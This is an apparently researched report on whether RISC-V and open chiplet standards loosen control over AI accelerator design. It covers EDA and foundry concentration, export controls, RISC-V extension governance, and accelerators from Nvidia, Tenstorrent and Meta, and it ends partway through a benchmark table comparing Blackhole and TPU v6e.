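# RISC-V, open chiplet standards and control over AI chip design

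## How an AI chip is designed and who can withhold the parts

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an instruction set architecture (ISA), a specification of the commands a processor understands. Anyone may build a processor that follows it without paying a licence fee. UCIe, short for Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express, is an industry standard for the link between chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins in one package to act as one chip. These two standards come up in arguments about who controls AI hardware because, in most of the chip business, a designer has to take key parts from one company on that company's terms.

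The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which mainly do the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are accelerators. Each works alongside a host CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and sends the accelerator its work. Designing an accelerator takes a year or two and requires many inputs, most of which the designer gets from others.

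### Before the factory

Chip design starts with the instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines the commands a processor can execute. A compiler translates a program into these commands, and any processor that implements the same ISA can run the result. Few CPU designers invent a new ISA, since no existing software would run on it. They typically license one from Intel or the British company Arm, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University; AMD has a licence from Intel, and Apple has one from Arm. Nvidia and AMD typically use their own ISAs for their AI chips, so no outside owner can withhold the GPU's main instruction set. Licensed ISAs are used in the host CPU and in the small control processors that many accelerators carry on the same silicon to schedule work and move data.

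The designer then needs cores. A core is a processor design that implements an ISA, and a firm can either write its own or license one, most often from Arm. The designer also needs other IP blocks, which are ready-made pieces of chip design that one firm licenses to another. An accelerator has to exchange data with the host CPU, its memory, the network and neighbouring dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer), and designers commonly buy the circuits for this because they are hard to get right. Esteve (2025), in *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high*, put worldwide sales of IP blocks, including cores, at $8.5 billion for 2024. Arm had 44% of the market and the American company Synopsys had 23%. With Cadence and Alphawave, the four companies had 75%, up from 72% a year earlier. Arm earns its share mostly from processors, while the other three lead in interface circuits,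 including those for UCIe. A designer who adopts UCIe, the shared chiplet standard, may well therefore pay one of these companies for the circuit that implements it.

Designers next need electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a design into something a factory can make. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) describes the sequence. Engineers describe the chip in a hardware language such as Verilog, and a synthesis tool maps that description onto a library of small standard circuits. A place-and-route tool then positions the circuits and the billions of wires between them, which takes two or three months and dozens of attempts. Signoff tools check timing and power, and physical verification tools check the layout against the manufacturer's rules, which number more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre (3nm) generation. The designer then sends the finished files to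 the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the EDA market. Some individual steps are even more concentrated, with one Synopsys product holding more than 90% of the market for timing signoff and one Siemens product more than 85% for physical verification. Designers can't easily avoid these companies, because manufacturers specify which signoff and verification tools their customers must use, and changing a tool early in the sequence means rerunning every later step. Synopsys and Cadence are also two of the three largest sellers of IP blocks, so a designer who falls out with either one could lose access to its IP blocks as well as its software.

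### From tape-out to finished package

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures cover both old and new manufacturing processes. For the advanced processes that accelerators use, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share at about 90%. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), TSMC is for now the only supplier at 3nm, because Samsung and Intel are behind and customers, who settle most designs one to three years ahead, can't switch quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls TSMC the "kingmaker" among customers who want 3nm capacity and projects that AI will use 86%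 of 3nm output in 2027.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the compute dies. Three companies share nearly all of the market. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein based on Korean export statistics and reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026). This competition gives buyers some choice, but only among the same three sellers.

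Packaging joins logic and memory. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), compute dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a layer that carries dense wiring between them. CoWoS capacity has been short since 2023, and TrendForce reports that customers have turned to outside packaging firms such as SPIL and Amkor and to a rival technology from Intel. TrendForce cites an estimate for 2026 of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 from outside firms. It expects the shortage to begin easing by 2027.

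In 2025, a newcomer with a good design was probably most likely to get stuck on memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity that year, and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI inferred these shares from company revenues and chip specifications because nobody publishes the real volumes, but the gap between 90% and 12% is far too wide to be explained by estimation error. A start-up could in principle have found a foundry to make its logic dies but been unable to get memory or packaging for them. Since then, 3nm wafers have become scarce as well.

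A finished accelerator is also useless without software. It needs drivers, a compiler and a library of tuned routines so that a model written in a common framework such as PyTorch can run on it at a decent speed. Nvidia's version is CUDA, which is proprietary and serves Nvidia's own GPUs. A rival doesn't strictly need CUDA, but it has to write its own equivalent and find developers willing to move their work over. The difficulty is mainly that no supplier sells this software ready-made for a new chip, rather than that somebody withholds it.

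### An open ISA is not an open chip

RISC-V is an ISA, a specification that sets out what each command must do, such as adding two numbers, and which pattern of bits stands for it. The circuit is left entirely to the designer. CSET and many others call RISC-V an "open-source ISA", which wrongly suggests a processor design that one could download and send to a factory.

An open-source core is a processor design whose code is published for others to copy and change, such as Rocket, a RISC-V core from the University of California, Berkeley. Many RISC-V cores are not open-source. A company can write a core to the free specification, keep the code to itself and charge customers to use it, as the American firm SiFive does.

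Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a set of masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print one design, costs about $40 million for leading-edge chips. If the chip comes back with a fault and needs another round, that costs $50–100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months. An open ISA saves its user a licence fee and a negotiation, and an open-source core also saves some engineering, perhaps a lot, but neither reduces the cost of the masks.

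### Who can say no

A design chokepoint is a design input with so few suppliers that a government or a company can deny it to others. EDA tools are the clearest case. The instruction set of a host CPU can also be one, but a GPU's is not, because the GPU's designer writes it in-house. Suppliers of foundry capacity, HBM and packaging have the same kind of power at the next stage, manufacturing.

That power comes in two forms, and the word "licence" is used for both. One is control by contract, where a company that owns a design or a tool refuses to license it or offers terms the other side can't accept. Most EDA customers now pay for access over a fixed period, and Kundojjala and colleagues point out that a customer who stops paying loses the tools. Suppliers normally want to sell, though. The big EDA vendors keep at least 95% of their customers for core tools each year and write annual price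 rises of 3–7% into their contracts, so customers face higher prices much more often than a refusal. Shortages can also shut a customer out without anyone intending it. According to TrendForce, Nvidia anticipated shortages and booked wafers, packaging and HBM early, while Google was slower to secure components and ran short.

The other form is control by law. A government forbids a sale unless it has granted an export licence, even if the supplier wants to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the US government told EDA companies in May 2025 that they would need licences to sell in China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. A designer who loses one vendor in a commercial dispute can try another, but a government can cut off access to several vendors on the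 same day and restore it as part of a trade deal. Such controls also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys's Chinese revenue, excluding a company it had just acquired, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year as restrictions tightened and local EDA firms took business in older generations of chips.

The agency behind that episode was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Some of the rules depend on the item and others on the buyer. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, including Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of September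 2025, the list did not include Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, and that the company could still buy American chipmaking equipment. BIS can also reach firms outside the United States through the foreign direct product rule. Since 2020 that rule has applied US controls to any company in the world that uses American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

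The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, along with servicing of that equipment by Americans. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by changing its performance thresholds, and it extended the controls to Chinese design firms that use American EDA tools. Observers saw the extension as an attempt to stop those firms from sending advanced designs to foundries outside China. BIS added HBM to the controls in December 2024, then loosened them in January 2026, when it began to review sales of certain powerful Nvidia and AMD chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). It tightened them again in November 2026 with a rule on remote access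 to chips and on chips from designers it has not approved (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Washington can do all this because so much of the supply chain lies in the United States and friendly countries. According to Khawam, American companies control chip design, TSMC and other partners control manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies control the equipment. US export controls have mostly not covered instruction sets. After the October 2023 rules, CSET noted that BIS controlled chip architectures only in narrow circumstances.

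### The claim for open standards

People hope that RISC-V and UCIe will free some of the inputs from outside control, so that many firms, rather than a handful, could build competitive accelerators. If an ISA is free for everyone, no owner can refuse it or raise its price, and a firm can write its own core, use a published one or choose among vendors. If chiplets from different companies connect through a common link, a firm can design only the die for which it has a good idea and buy the others. Members of the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party feared a version of this outcome, and wrote to the Commerce Secretary in November 2023 with the concern that RISC-V would help China's chip designers and so undermine the export controls.

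The first half of the claim is fairly safe, although open standards remove less of a barrier than it suggests, because the big accelerator designers mostly write their own instruction sets anyway. The inference marked by "so" needs much more support. A competitive accelerator has to come near Nvidia's or Google's chips in speed and cost, and its maker has to be able to get it manufactured in quantity. Open standards can make that possible only if the instruction set and the link between dies are a large part of what now keeps new firms out, compared with the design tools, the foundry, the memory, the packaging and the software.

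## What RISC-V makes free and what it does not

RISC-V began in May 2010 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its designers made a small set of instructions compulsory and almost everything else optional, so that the same ISA could be used in both a washing machine controller and a server. A chipmaker can choose which optional instructions to include and add new ones, but this freedom makes software harder to share between chips.

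### A small base with optional parts

A designer starts from one of four base instruction sets. They differ in the width of memory addresses and in the number of registers, the small storage slots inside a processor that instructions work on. The 32-bit base has about 40 instructions, which add, compare, jump and move data to and from memory. An optional extension, M, adds multiplication, and another, V, adds operations on long rows of numbers. Most newer extensions have longer names that begin with Z. ServeTheHome's *Update on RISC-V Standards and Adoption at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by the core vendor SiFive, gives a total of roughly 200 extensions.

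An ordinary RISC-V instruction is 32 bits long, and its lowest seven bits, the opcode, identify the family it belongs to. RISC-V International, the association that maintains the specification, keeps standard extensions out of two opcodes, custom-0 and custom-1, and leaves two more free on 32-bit and 64-bit processors. A company can use these for its own instructions without worrying that a later standard will give the same bit pattern another meaning.

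### Adding a matrix-multiply instruction

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Suppose a designer wants a single instruction that multiplies two 16×16 blocks of numbers, or tiles, and adds the result to a third. The multiplication takes 16³ = 4,096 multiply-and-add steps but only 2 × 16² = 512 input numbers, so the chip can use each number 16 times after fetching it once. The designer would go about it roughly like this:

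1. Decide exactly what the instruction does. If the inputs are 8-bit integers, one tile takes up 2,048 bits, far more than an ordinary 64-bit register holds. The chip therefore needs new tile registers, and further instructions to fill and empty them.
2. Choose the bit pattern. The opcode custom-0 takes seven bits and the names of three registers take five bits each. The ten bits left over tell instructions apart, so one opcode has room for 1,024 instructions of this form.
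3. Build the circuit. The processor's decoder has to recognise the pattern and pass the work to a block of multipliers. Some vendors sell cores with a socket for this. The Chinese firm Nuclei offers such an interface on its NI1000 core, according to Design & Reuse's *Nuclei Releases the NI1000 Series General-Purpose Compute Core*.
4. Test the instruction by itself and in combination with everything else the processor might be doing, such as handling an error halfway through a multiplication.
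5. Change the operating system so that it saves the tile registers when it switches between programs. Otherwise one program would overwrite another's numbers.

Before the compiler can use the instruction, the designer has to add it to the assembler, which turns instruction names into bit patterns, and the disassembler, which does the reverse. SpacemiT, a Chinese chip company, proposed such changes for its own matrix instructions in June 2026, along with new tests, according to binutils Newspaper's *RISC-V* (2026), a digest of a mailing list for these tools. LLVM (2026), a widely used open-source compiler project, received similar changes in April for a draft standard extension, and its developers marked the new instructions as experimental.

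A programmer can now write the instruction by hand. The next step is usually to add an intrinsic, which looks like an ordinary C function but which the compiler replaces with the new instruction. Getting the compiler to use the instruction automatically takes much more work. The compiler has to recognize a matrix multiplication in an AI model, cut large matrices into tiles that fit the hardware, assign the tile registers, and order the loads so that the multipliers don't sit idle. *Tiling Support in SiFive's AI/ML Software Stack for RISC-V Vector-Matrix Extension* (Nenni, 2025) describes a talk by a SiFive compiler engineer about tiling.

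The designer needs nobody's permission for any of these steps and may keep the result secret. However, programs that use the instruction will run only on chips that have it. The designer also has to maintain a private version of the compiler for as long as customers use the chip, unless the public compiler projects accept the changes.

### What the vector and matrix extensions standardise

RISC-V International ratified the vector extension in November 2021, according to its list *Ratified ISA Extensions*. A vector instruction applies one operation to many numbers at once. With Intel's AVX-512, software has to target a particular vector width. RISC-V specifies 32 vector registers and lets each designer choose their length. The program checks how many numbers the chip can take, processes that many and repeats until it has finished. To add two lists of 1,000 32-bit numbers, the same compiled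 program would need 250 rounds on a chip with 128-bit registers, which takes four pairs at a time, and 32 rounds on a chip with 1,024-bit registers.

How fast RISC-V code runs depends on the chip. *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) uses standard scientific-computing benchmarks to compare RISC-V vector hardware from SiFive, SpacemiT and Sophon with Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processor. Vector instructions gave large gains over ordinary ones on the RISC-V chips, but the tests also revealed problems specific to each chip's hardware.

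RISC-V International has three groups working on three designs for matrix operations. The designs differ mainly in where the chip stores the numbers, which determines how much extra silicon it needs and how fast it can be.

| Proposal | Where the inputs sit | Where the result sits | A recent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated (IME) | Vector registers | Vector registers | LLVM gained experimental support for a draft, April 2026 |
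| Vector-matrix (VME) | Vector registers | New accumulator tiles | The steering committee approved the group's charter, February 2026 |
| Attached (AME) | New matrix registers | New matrix registers | The group withdrew a vote on number formats, December 2025 |

IME adds the least hardware because it treats existing vector registers as tiles. According to SemiWiki, VME keeps running totals in large accumulators close to the arithmetic units, which allows high throughput. AME has its own registers, comes closest to a separate matrix engine, and uses the most silicon.

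The overlap between IME and VME has caused a dispute. According to the minutes in RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026), Guy Lemieux, who represents community and individual members, warned that two similar but distinct designs could split the software. Greg Favor of Qualcomm, who chairs the technical steering committee, and others answered that the designs differ too much to merge easily, and that VME's accumulators allow speeds IME can't reach. The committee rejected a proposal to require the VME group to analyse whether the two could converge. Members also worried about time, because the matrix work was already behind schedule. Work continues on a common programming interface, which would let programmers use the same source code for both designs even if the compiled programs remain incompatible.

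No matrix extension seems to have become a standard by November 2026. When Nuclei released its NI1000 that month with support for VME, it said only that it expected VME to be standardised first. *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026), 东方财富网's report on the year's main RISC-V conference in China, says that He Ning, chief technology officer of the Chinese chip company ESWIN, gave a timeline in October. He said the matrix specification needed another one or two years to take shape and reach products, and two or three more before products sold in volume. In *RISC-V Vector Is Expanding*, fprox expects RISC-V International to ratify a much smaller extension first, with seven instructions that multiply and add groups of four 8-bit integers.

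A company that wants matrix instructions in a chip today must therefore design its own or adopt a draft that might still change. This matters little to a large accelerator designer, which would have designed its own instructions anyway. A start-up that hoped to use finished matrix software from other RISC-V users will have to wait.

### Fragmentation and profiles

An ISA is fragmented when chips that nominally share it can't run the same programs. With ten optional extensions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A company that distributes compiled software, such as the publisher of a Linux distribution, can't build and test a version for each. It can use only the instructions that every chip has, which wastes the better hardware, or it can ship several versions of the important routines and have the program pick one when it runs. Private instructions make this harder because outsiders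 may not know what they do. 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, an industry article from August 2026, blames fragmentation for a long period in which companies showed many RISC-V servers and sold few.

SiFive rejects the charge. It counts about 400 extensions for 64-bit Arm and 800 for 64-bit x86, the ISA of Intel and AMD processors, and points out that Arm has shipped four different vector architectures. SiFive sells RISC-V cores, but its comparison does show that an ISA can succeed with a long list of extensions. However, it leaves out that Intel and AMD decide between them what goes into an x86 chip, while any RISC-V designer can omit a standard feature or add a private one.

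RISC-V International defines profiles, which list the extensions a chip must have for its maker to claim compatibility. RVA23, which it ratified in October 2024, is the profile for 64-bit processors that run full operating systems such as Linux and Android. It requires the vector extension and the hypervisor extension, which lets one processor run several operating systems side by side. A software company can compile a program once for RVA23 and expect it to run on every chip that conforms.

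RVA23 covers only the processor core. A server also has to start up, find its storage and network cards, and report faults, and two machines with RVA23 processors might do these things differently. Version 1.0 of the server platform specification, released in June 2026, requires an RVA23 processor and adds common rules for start-up, for connecting devices over PCIe (the usual link between a processor and its expansion cards), for remote management and for recovery from hardware faults. The aim is for one copy of Linux to install on any conforming server. There is some evidence that this works. At the October conference, SiFive's Matt Langman said that Ubuntu 26.04 installs on the company's P870-D hardware with no extra porting.

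钛媒体's claim that RVA23 and the server specification remove the root of the fragmentation problem is too optimistic. Profiles still have optional parts, and Meng Jianyi, chief scientist at Alibaba's research arm, told the same conference that the number of optional and compulsory extensions still made it hard to unify the software. Profiles also don't set a minimum speed. Krste Asanović, RISC-V International's chief architect, complained that some vendors had barely met the minimum requirements for servers. The association has started to publish guidance on which operations programmers can assume are fast, so that they don't have to adapt their code to weak chips.

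RVA23 helps make RISC-V host CPUs interchangeable. Its larger limitation for AI is that there is no standard matrix extension for it to include, so code written for one company's matrix unit still won't run on another's.

### Who owns the specification and who votes on it

The RISC-V manual has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, change and build on it as long as they give credit. The licence covers copyright but expressly excludes patents and trademarks. A company that builds its own RISC-V core pays no fee to use the instruction set but could still infringe a patent on, say, a method of predicting which instruction comes next. RISC-V International owns the trademark and sets the conditions for using the name. If a country or company fell out with the association, it could keep using the published instructions or develop its own version of them, but perhaps not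 under the RISC-V name.

RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* sets out six stages for new specifications. A working group drafts the text, members have two weeks to review a stable version, and an architecture committee checks whether it is complete. Anyone can then comment for 30 days. The technical steering committee votes on whether to send the specification to the board of directors, which ratifies it. In April 2026 the committee voted 16 to 0, with three abstentions, to send the server platform specification to the board, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*.

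The committee had 29 voting members in May 2026, according to RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026). Twelve came from Chinese companies and institutes, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. American companies such as Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Microsoft had somewhat fewer seats, and the rest went to Europeans, a Brazilian ministry and others. Members in the top tier, called "premier", can each have their own seat, while lower tiers elect a few shared representatives. 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026) reports 89 Chinese and 87 American member organisations, together 42% of the total. Chinese organisations made up 50% of premier members and American ones 38%.

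Neither side could therefore win a steering committee vote alone if everyone took part, although many members miss meetings. Votes also matter less here than in a company that owns an ISA, because a member who loses a vote can still use everything already published and can build the rejected feature as a private extension. The winning side decides the standard version, which public compilers and operating systems are likely to support.

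In March 2020 the association moved from the United States to Switzerland, partly to protect itself from geopolitics. As CSET points out, BIS can't stop a Swiss body from publishing a standard or admitting Chinese members, but it could restrict what American firms contribute.

Recognition by international standards bodies would make the RISC-V specification even more neutral. In late 2025, JTC 1, the joint information-technology committee of ISO and IEC, approved RISC-V International as a submitter. The association can now put a finished specification to a vote of national standards bodies instead of starting a new draft inside ISO. Each specification must still win its vote to become an ISO/IEC standard.

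### How Arm and x86 licences differ

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. A core licence lets the customer build a processor designed by Arm into its own chip. An architecture licence lets the customer design its own core, as Apple does, but the core has to follow Arm's instruction set. Customers generally pay an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip. 钛媒体 cites these payments and the limits on customising Arm's designs as reasons for Qualcomm's turn to RISC-V in watches and other wearables.

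An x86 licence is much harder to get, and Intel and AMD make nearly all x86 processors. The x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *ACE v2 / AVX10.3 Architecture Specification* (2026), which the two companies released in October, shows the difference between a published specification and a free one. Anyone can read it, republish it in full and write software for the x86 products it refers to, but it grants no right to modify it or to build a processor that executes the instructions.

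### Alibaba and Arm's Neoverse V cores

The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm would not sell Alibaba its Neoverse V cores, then its fastest designs for servers. Arm had concluded that the American and British governments wouldn't grant export licences for them. Alibaba could still buy slower Arm designs.

Press reports traced the decision to the Wassenaar Arrangement rather than to the American chip controls of October 2022, which had come out two months earlier. Under the arrangement, about 40 countries agree on lists of dual-use technology that each then controls under its own law. The entry that probably applied covers technology for developing processor cores that can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. Neoverse V1 has two 256-bit vector units, so it can produce eight.

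The Alibaba case only partly supports the argument, sometimes made by RISC-V advocates, that China needs an open ISA. The Wassenaar limit applies to a core's performance, whatever its instruction set. If a British or American company had offered Alibaba an equally fast proprietary RISC-V core, the company would have faced the same export licensing question. Alibaba already had access to the Arm instruction set but couldn't get a particular core design. An open ISA let it design cores itself without a licence from Arm, and its research division now designs RISC-V server cores, but it had to find the engineers and the time.

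### What a user still has to build or buy

A fast core is the first big expense. The ISA doesn't specify how to predict branches, reorder instructions or keep data close to the core, and these techniques account for much of the difference between a cheap controller and a server processor. A company can hire a team to develop them, license a core from a vendor such as SiFive or Andes, or use an open-source design such as China's XiangShan. The choice of vendors can also shrink. Qualcomm bought Ventana, which designed high-performance RISC-V cores, in December 2025, and Rivos, another RISC-V start-up, had become part of Meta by February 2026. Newcomers are free to replace them because the ISA is open, but there is no guarantee that any will.

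A general-purpose core is only part of an accelerator chip. Nuclei says its AI-oriented cores are meant to work alongside GPUs and other accelerators, not replace them. The user still has to design or license the large matrix engine and work out how to keep it supplied with data.

Verification means checking that a design does what it should before anyone pays for masks. RISC-V International publishes free tests of whether a core follows the specification, and developers can compare a core's behaviour with the free Sail reference model. These cover only the standard instructions, so they can't show that a private matrix instruction works. A core can also pass them and still fail when hundreds of instructions overlap in an unusual order. The fee for a licensed core covers much of this testing, but users who write their own core have to do it all themselves.

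RISC-V doesn't supply the interface circuits either. Its server platform specification requires PCIe, for instance, but each chip designer has to develop the PCIe circuit or buy it as an IP block. Export controls can apply to such IP blocks and to EDA tools whichever ISA the chip uses.

Software takes longest. At the October conference, Asanović said that getting a program to run on RISC-V at all was the relatively easy step, and that the next was tuning it to run fast. He expected RISC-V to take a long time to really displace other architectures in data centres. Chen Zhibiao, who heads the Chinese database company YashanDB, said his engineers had got their database to work on RISC-V that year, but it was still well behind in the tasks where speed mattered most. He Ning also considers software the biggest obstacle, but thinks newcomers have a better chance in running finished models (inference)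 than in training them. Inference needs simpler software, so a company can begin with a few kinds of model and add others once those run well.

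## AI accelerators that use RISC-V and how they have fared

An AI computer can use RISC-V cores in three roles. Small control processors inside an accelerator handle tasks such as starting the chip and managing its power. Programmable cores beside the accelerator's matrix units control those units and supply them with data. A RISC-V processor can also be the host CPU. Companies that advertise a "RISC-V accelerator" usually mean the cores beside the matrix units, though the small control processors are probably the most common use.

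### Control processors in Nvidia's GPUs

For years Nvidia's GPUs contained small control processors called Falcon, which used Nvidia's own instruction set. When Falcon no longer met its needs, Nvidia compared the alternatives and announced in 2016 that it would move to RISC-V. A recent Nvidia GPU has between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores, and the company estimated that it would ship about a billion cores in 2024. One of these cores, the GPU System Processor, sets up and manages the GPU, which the driver on the host CPU used to do.

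Customers don't write programs for Nvidia's RISC-V cores and would hardly notice if the company replaced them with Arm cores. RISC-V spares Nvidia a royalty on each core and lets its engineers add instructions freely. The AI arithmetic still runs on Nvidia's own instruction set, and CUDA remains proprietary.

### One multiplication in a Tensix core

Tenstorrent, a company founded in Toronto in 2016 and led by the chip designer Jim Keller, gives RISC-V a larger role. Its current chip, Blackhole, is a grid of 120 small computers called Tensix cores. Each core has 1.5 megabytes of memory, a matrix unit, a vector unit, connections to two on-chip networks, and five simple 32-bit RISC-V processors, which Tenstorrent calls "baby cores" (Moritz and Dong, *Libtt*, 2026). Two baby cores move data, and three control the arithmetic.

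Tensix cores store numbers in tiles of 32 × 32. To multiply two tiles, a Tensix core goes through these steps:

1. One of the data-moving baby cores tells the network to copy both tiles from the chip's main memory into the Tensix core's own memory. With 16-bit numbers, each tile takes up 2,048 bytes.
2. The first control baby core directs a circuit called the unpacker, which loads the numbers into the registers of the matrix unit.
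3. The second issues 16 instructions to the matrix unit. Each instruction performs 2,048 multiplications and as many additions, for a total of 32,768 multiplications, or 32³.
4. The third directs the packer, which writes the result back to the Tensix core's memory.
5. The other data-moving baby core sends the result to main memory or to another Tensix core.

All five baby cores work at once, so the next tiles arrive while the matrix unit processes the current ones. The matrix unit's multipliers are narrow, so one pass uses only the leading bits of each number. Full 16-bit precision takes four passes, or 64 instructions per pair of tiles. The vector unit handles functions other than matrix multiplication. It is more precise but much slower, processing 32 values per instruction.

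The baby cores do none of the model's arithmetic. Each can start at most one instruction per clock cycle, so multiplying the numbers on a baby core would be about two thousand times slower than on the matrix unit. *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator* (2026) reports that the numbers never pass through the control baby cores, because that would hold up the arithmetic units.

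The instructions in step 3 aren't RISC-V instructions either. They belong to a separate instruction set that Tenstorrent designed and published. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026) describes a private RISC-V instruction, `.ttinsn`, that Tenstorrent added so that a control baby core can pass a command to the arithmetic units. This illustrates the freedom to extend RISC-V. It also means that the best-known RISC-V accelerator does its matrix multiplication with an in-house instruction set, much as Nvidia's GPUs do.

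### Meta's MTIA

Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of RISC-V accelerators, according to its *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). It develops the chips, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), with Broadcom, and uses most of them to recommend posts and choose ads. Tenstorrent seems to have sold far fewer RISC-V accelerators than Meta has deployed.

The second-generation chip, MTIA 2i, has a grid of 64 processing elements. Each contains two RISC-V cores and a set of fixed-function units for matrix multiplication, vector operations, rearranging data and copying it in and out. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Triton for MTIA* that the cores send commands to these units without waiting for the results. Each element has two cores because one might not issue commands fast enough to keep every unit busy.

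Unlike Tenstorrent's baby cores, Meta's RISC-V cores do some of the arithmetic. One of the two in each element can execute vector instructions. Meta's compiler uses the fixed-function units when it can, because they are fastest, and uses the RISC-V cores for operations or number formats that those units don't support. The chip can therefore still run an unusual model, though more slowly. This is useful because chip designers have to guess two years ahead what models will look like.

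In the newer MTIA 300, both cores in each element have vector instructions. The chip also has 16 "message engines", which exchange data with other accelerators and each contain another RISC-V core. Meta (2026) reports that heavy communication slows the matrix work by less than 0.5%, whereas on GPUs the slowdown can exceed 20% because the same circuits do both jobs. On a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, spread over 40 accelerators, communication was 3.9 times as fast as on an "equivalent GPU cluster". Meta doesn't name the GPU or give the total training time. These gains probably come mostly from the network hardware inside the package, which would work much the same with Arm control cores.

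MTIA 400 is the first MTIA chip that Meta considers competitive with leading commercial chips in raw performance. The trade publication xpu.pub also judged its specifications to be close to those of Nvidia's Blackwell. Meta had finished testing it in the lab by March 2026 and plans mass deployment of two successors for generative AI in 2027. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta planned to start producing an MTIA chip that month and roughly double its computing capacity.

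Meta has nevertheless continued to buy GPUs. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Meta expanded its chip partnerships with the two companies in October 2026, and that they agreed to buy $4 billion of its shares as part of the deal.

### Did instruction-set licences ever keep anyone out?

CSET's remark that AI chips typically use in-house instruction sets holds for the four companies one would most want to check.

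| Company | Instruction set for the AI arithmetic | Usual host CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own, with changes between GPU generations | x86, or Nvidia's own Arm-based CPUs |
| Google | Its own | x86 or Arm |
| Huawei | Its own, in the "Da Vinci" cores of its Ascend chips | Huawei's own Arm-based CPUs |
| Cambricon | Its own | Mostly x86 |

Zhu and colleagues describe Google's TPU as a VLIW ("very long instruction word") machine, in which the compiler packs commands for several units into one instruction. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, began in 2016. It grew out of a research group that published an instruction set for neural networks the same year.

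None of the four needed a licence from Arm or Intel for its main instruction set. Unlike most CPU designers, they could invent their own, because AI developers mostly write in PyTorch or a similar framework, and a compiler translates the model into the chip's instructions. Nvidia, for example, can change its GPUs' machine instructions between generations because its compiler produces an intermediate code, PTX, which the driver translates for each GPU.

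Licences matter more for the parts of the chip that do supporting work, such as control. Some of Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, use Arm cores for control, and RISC-V cores could replace them. In 2022 SiFive announced that Google was using its RISC-V X280 core alongside the matrix units of a TPU. But even before RISC-V, a company that couldn't or wouldn't license Arm for control cores had other options, including designing its own controller, as Nvidia did with Falcon. For the host CPU, an accelerator maker can buy a finished chip. Tenstorrent does this too, using an AMD x86 processor in its QuietBox 2 workstation.

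It is hard to find an accelerator company that an ISA licence kept out of the market. RISC-V mainly makes the controller cheaper and easier to develop. A company that designs its own controller has to write and maintain a compiler for it, whereas RISC-V already has free ones, which is why Moritz and Dong's software for Tenstorrent chips includes a copy of GCC. Arm also has free compilers, but it allows custom instructions only on some of its cores, so adding something like `.ttinsn` could have required negotiation.

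### Speed and price

Moritz and Dong ran the same model-serving software on one Blackhole card and on one Google TPU v6e, a 2024 chip. The figures show output in tokens (word fragments) per second.

| Model | Blackhole, 1 user | TPU v6e, 1 user | Blackhole, 16 users | TPU v6e, 16 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 131 | 408 | 1,270 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 120 | 206 | 1,178 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 74 | 252 | 806 |

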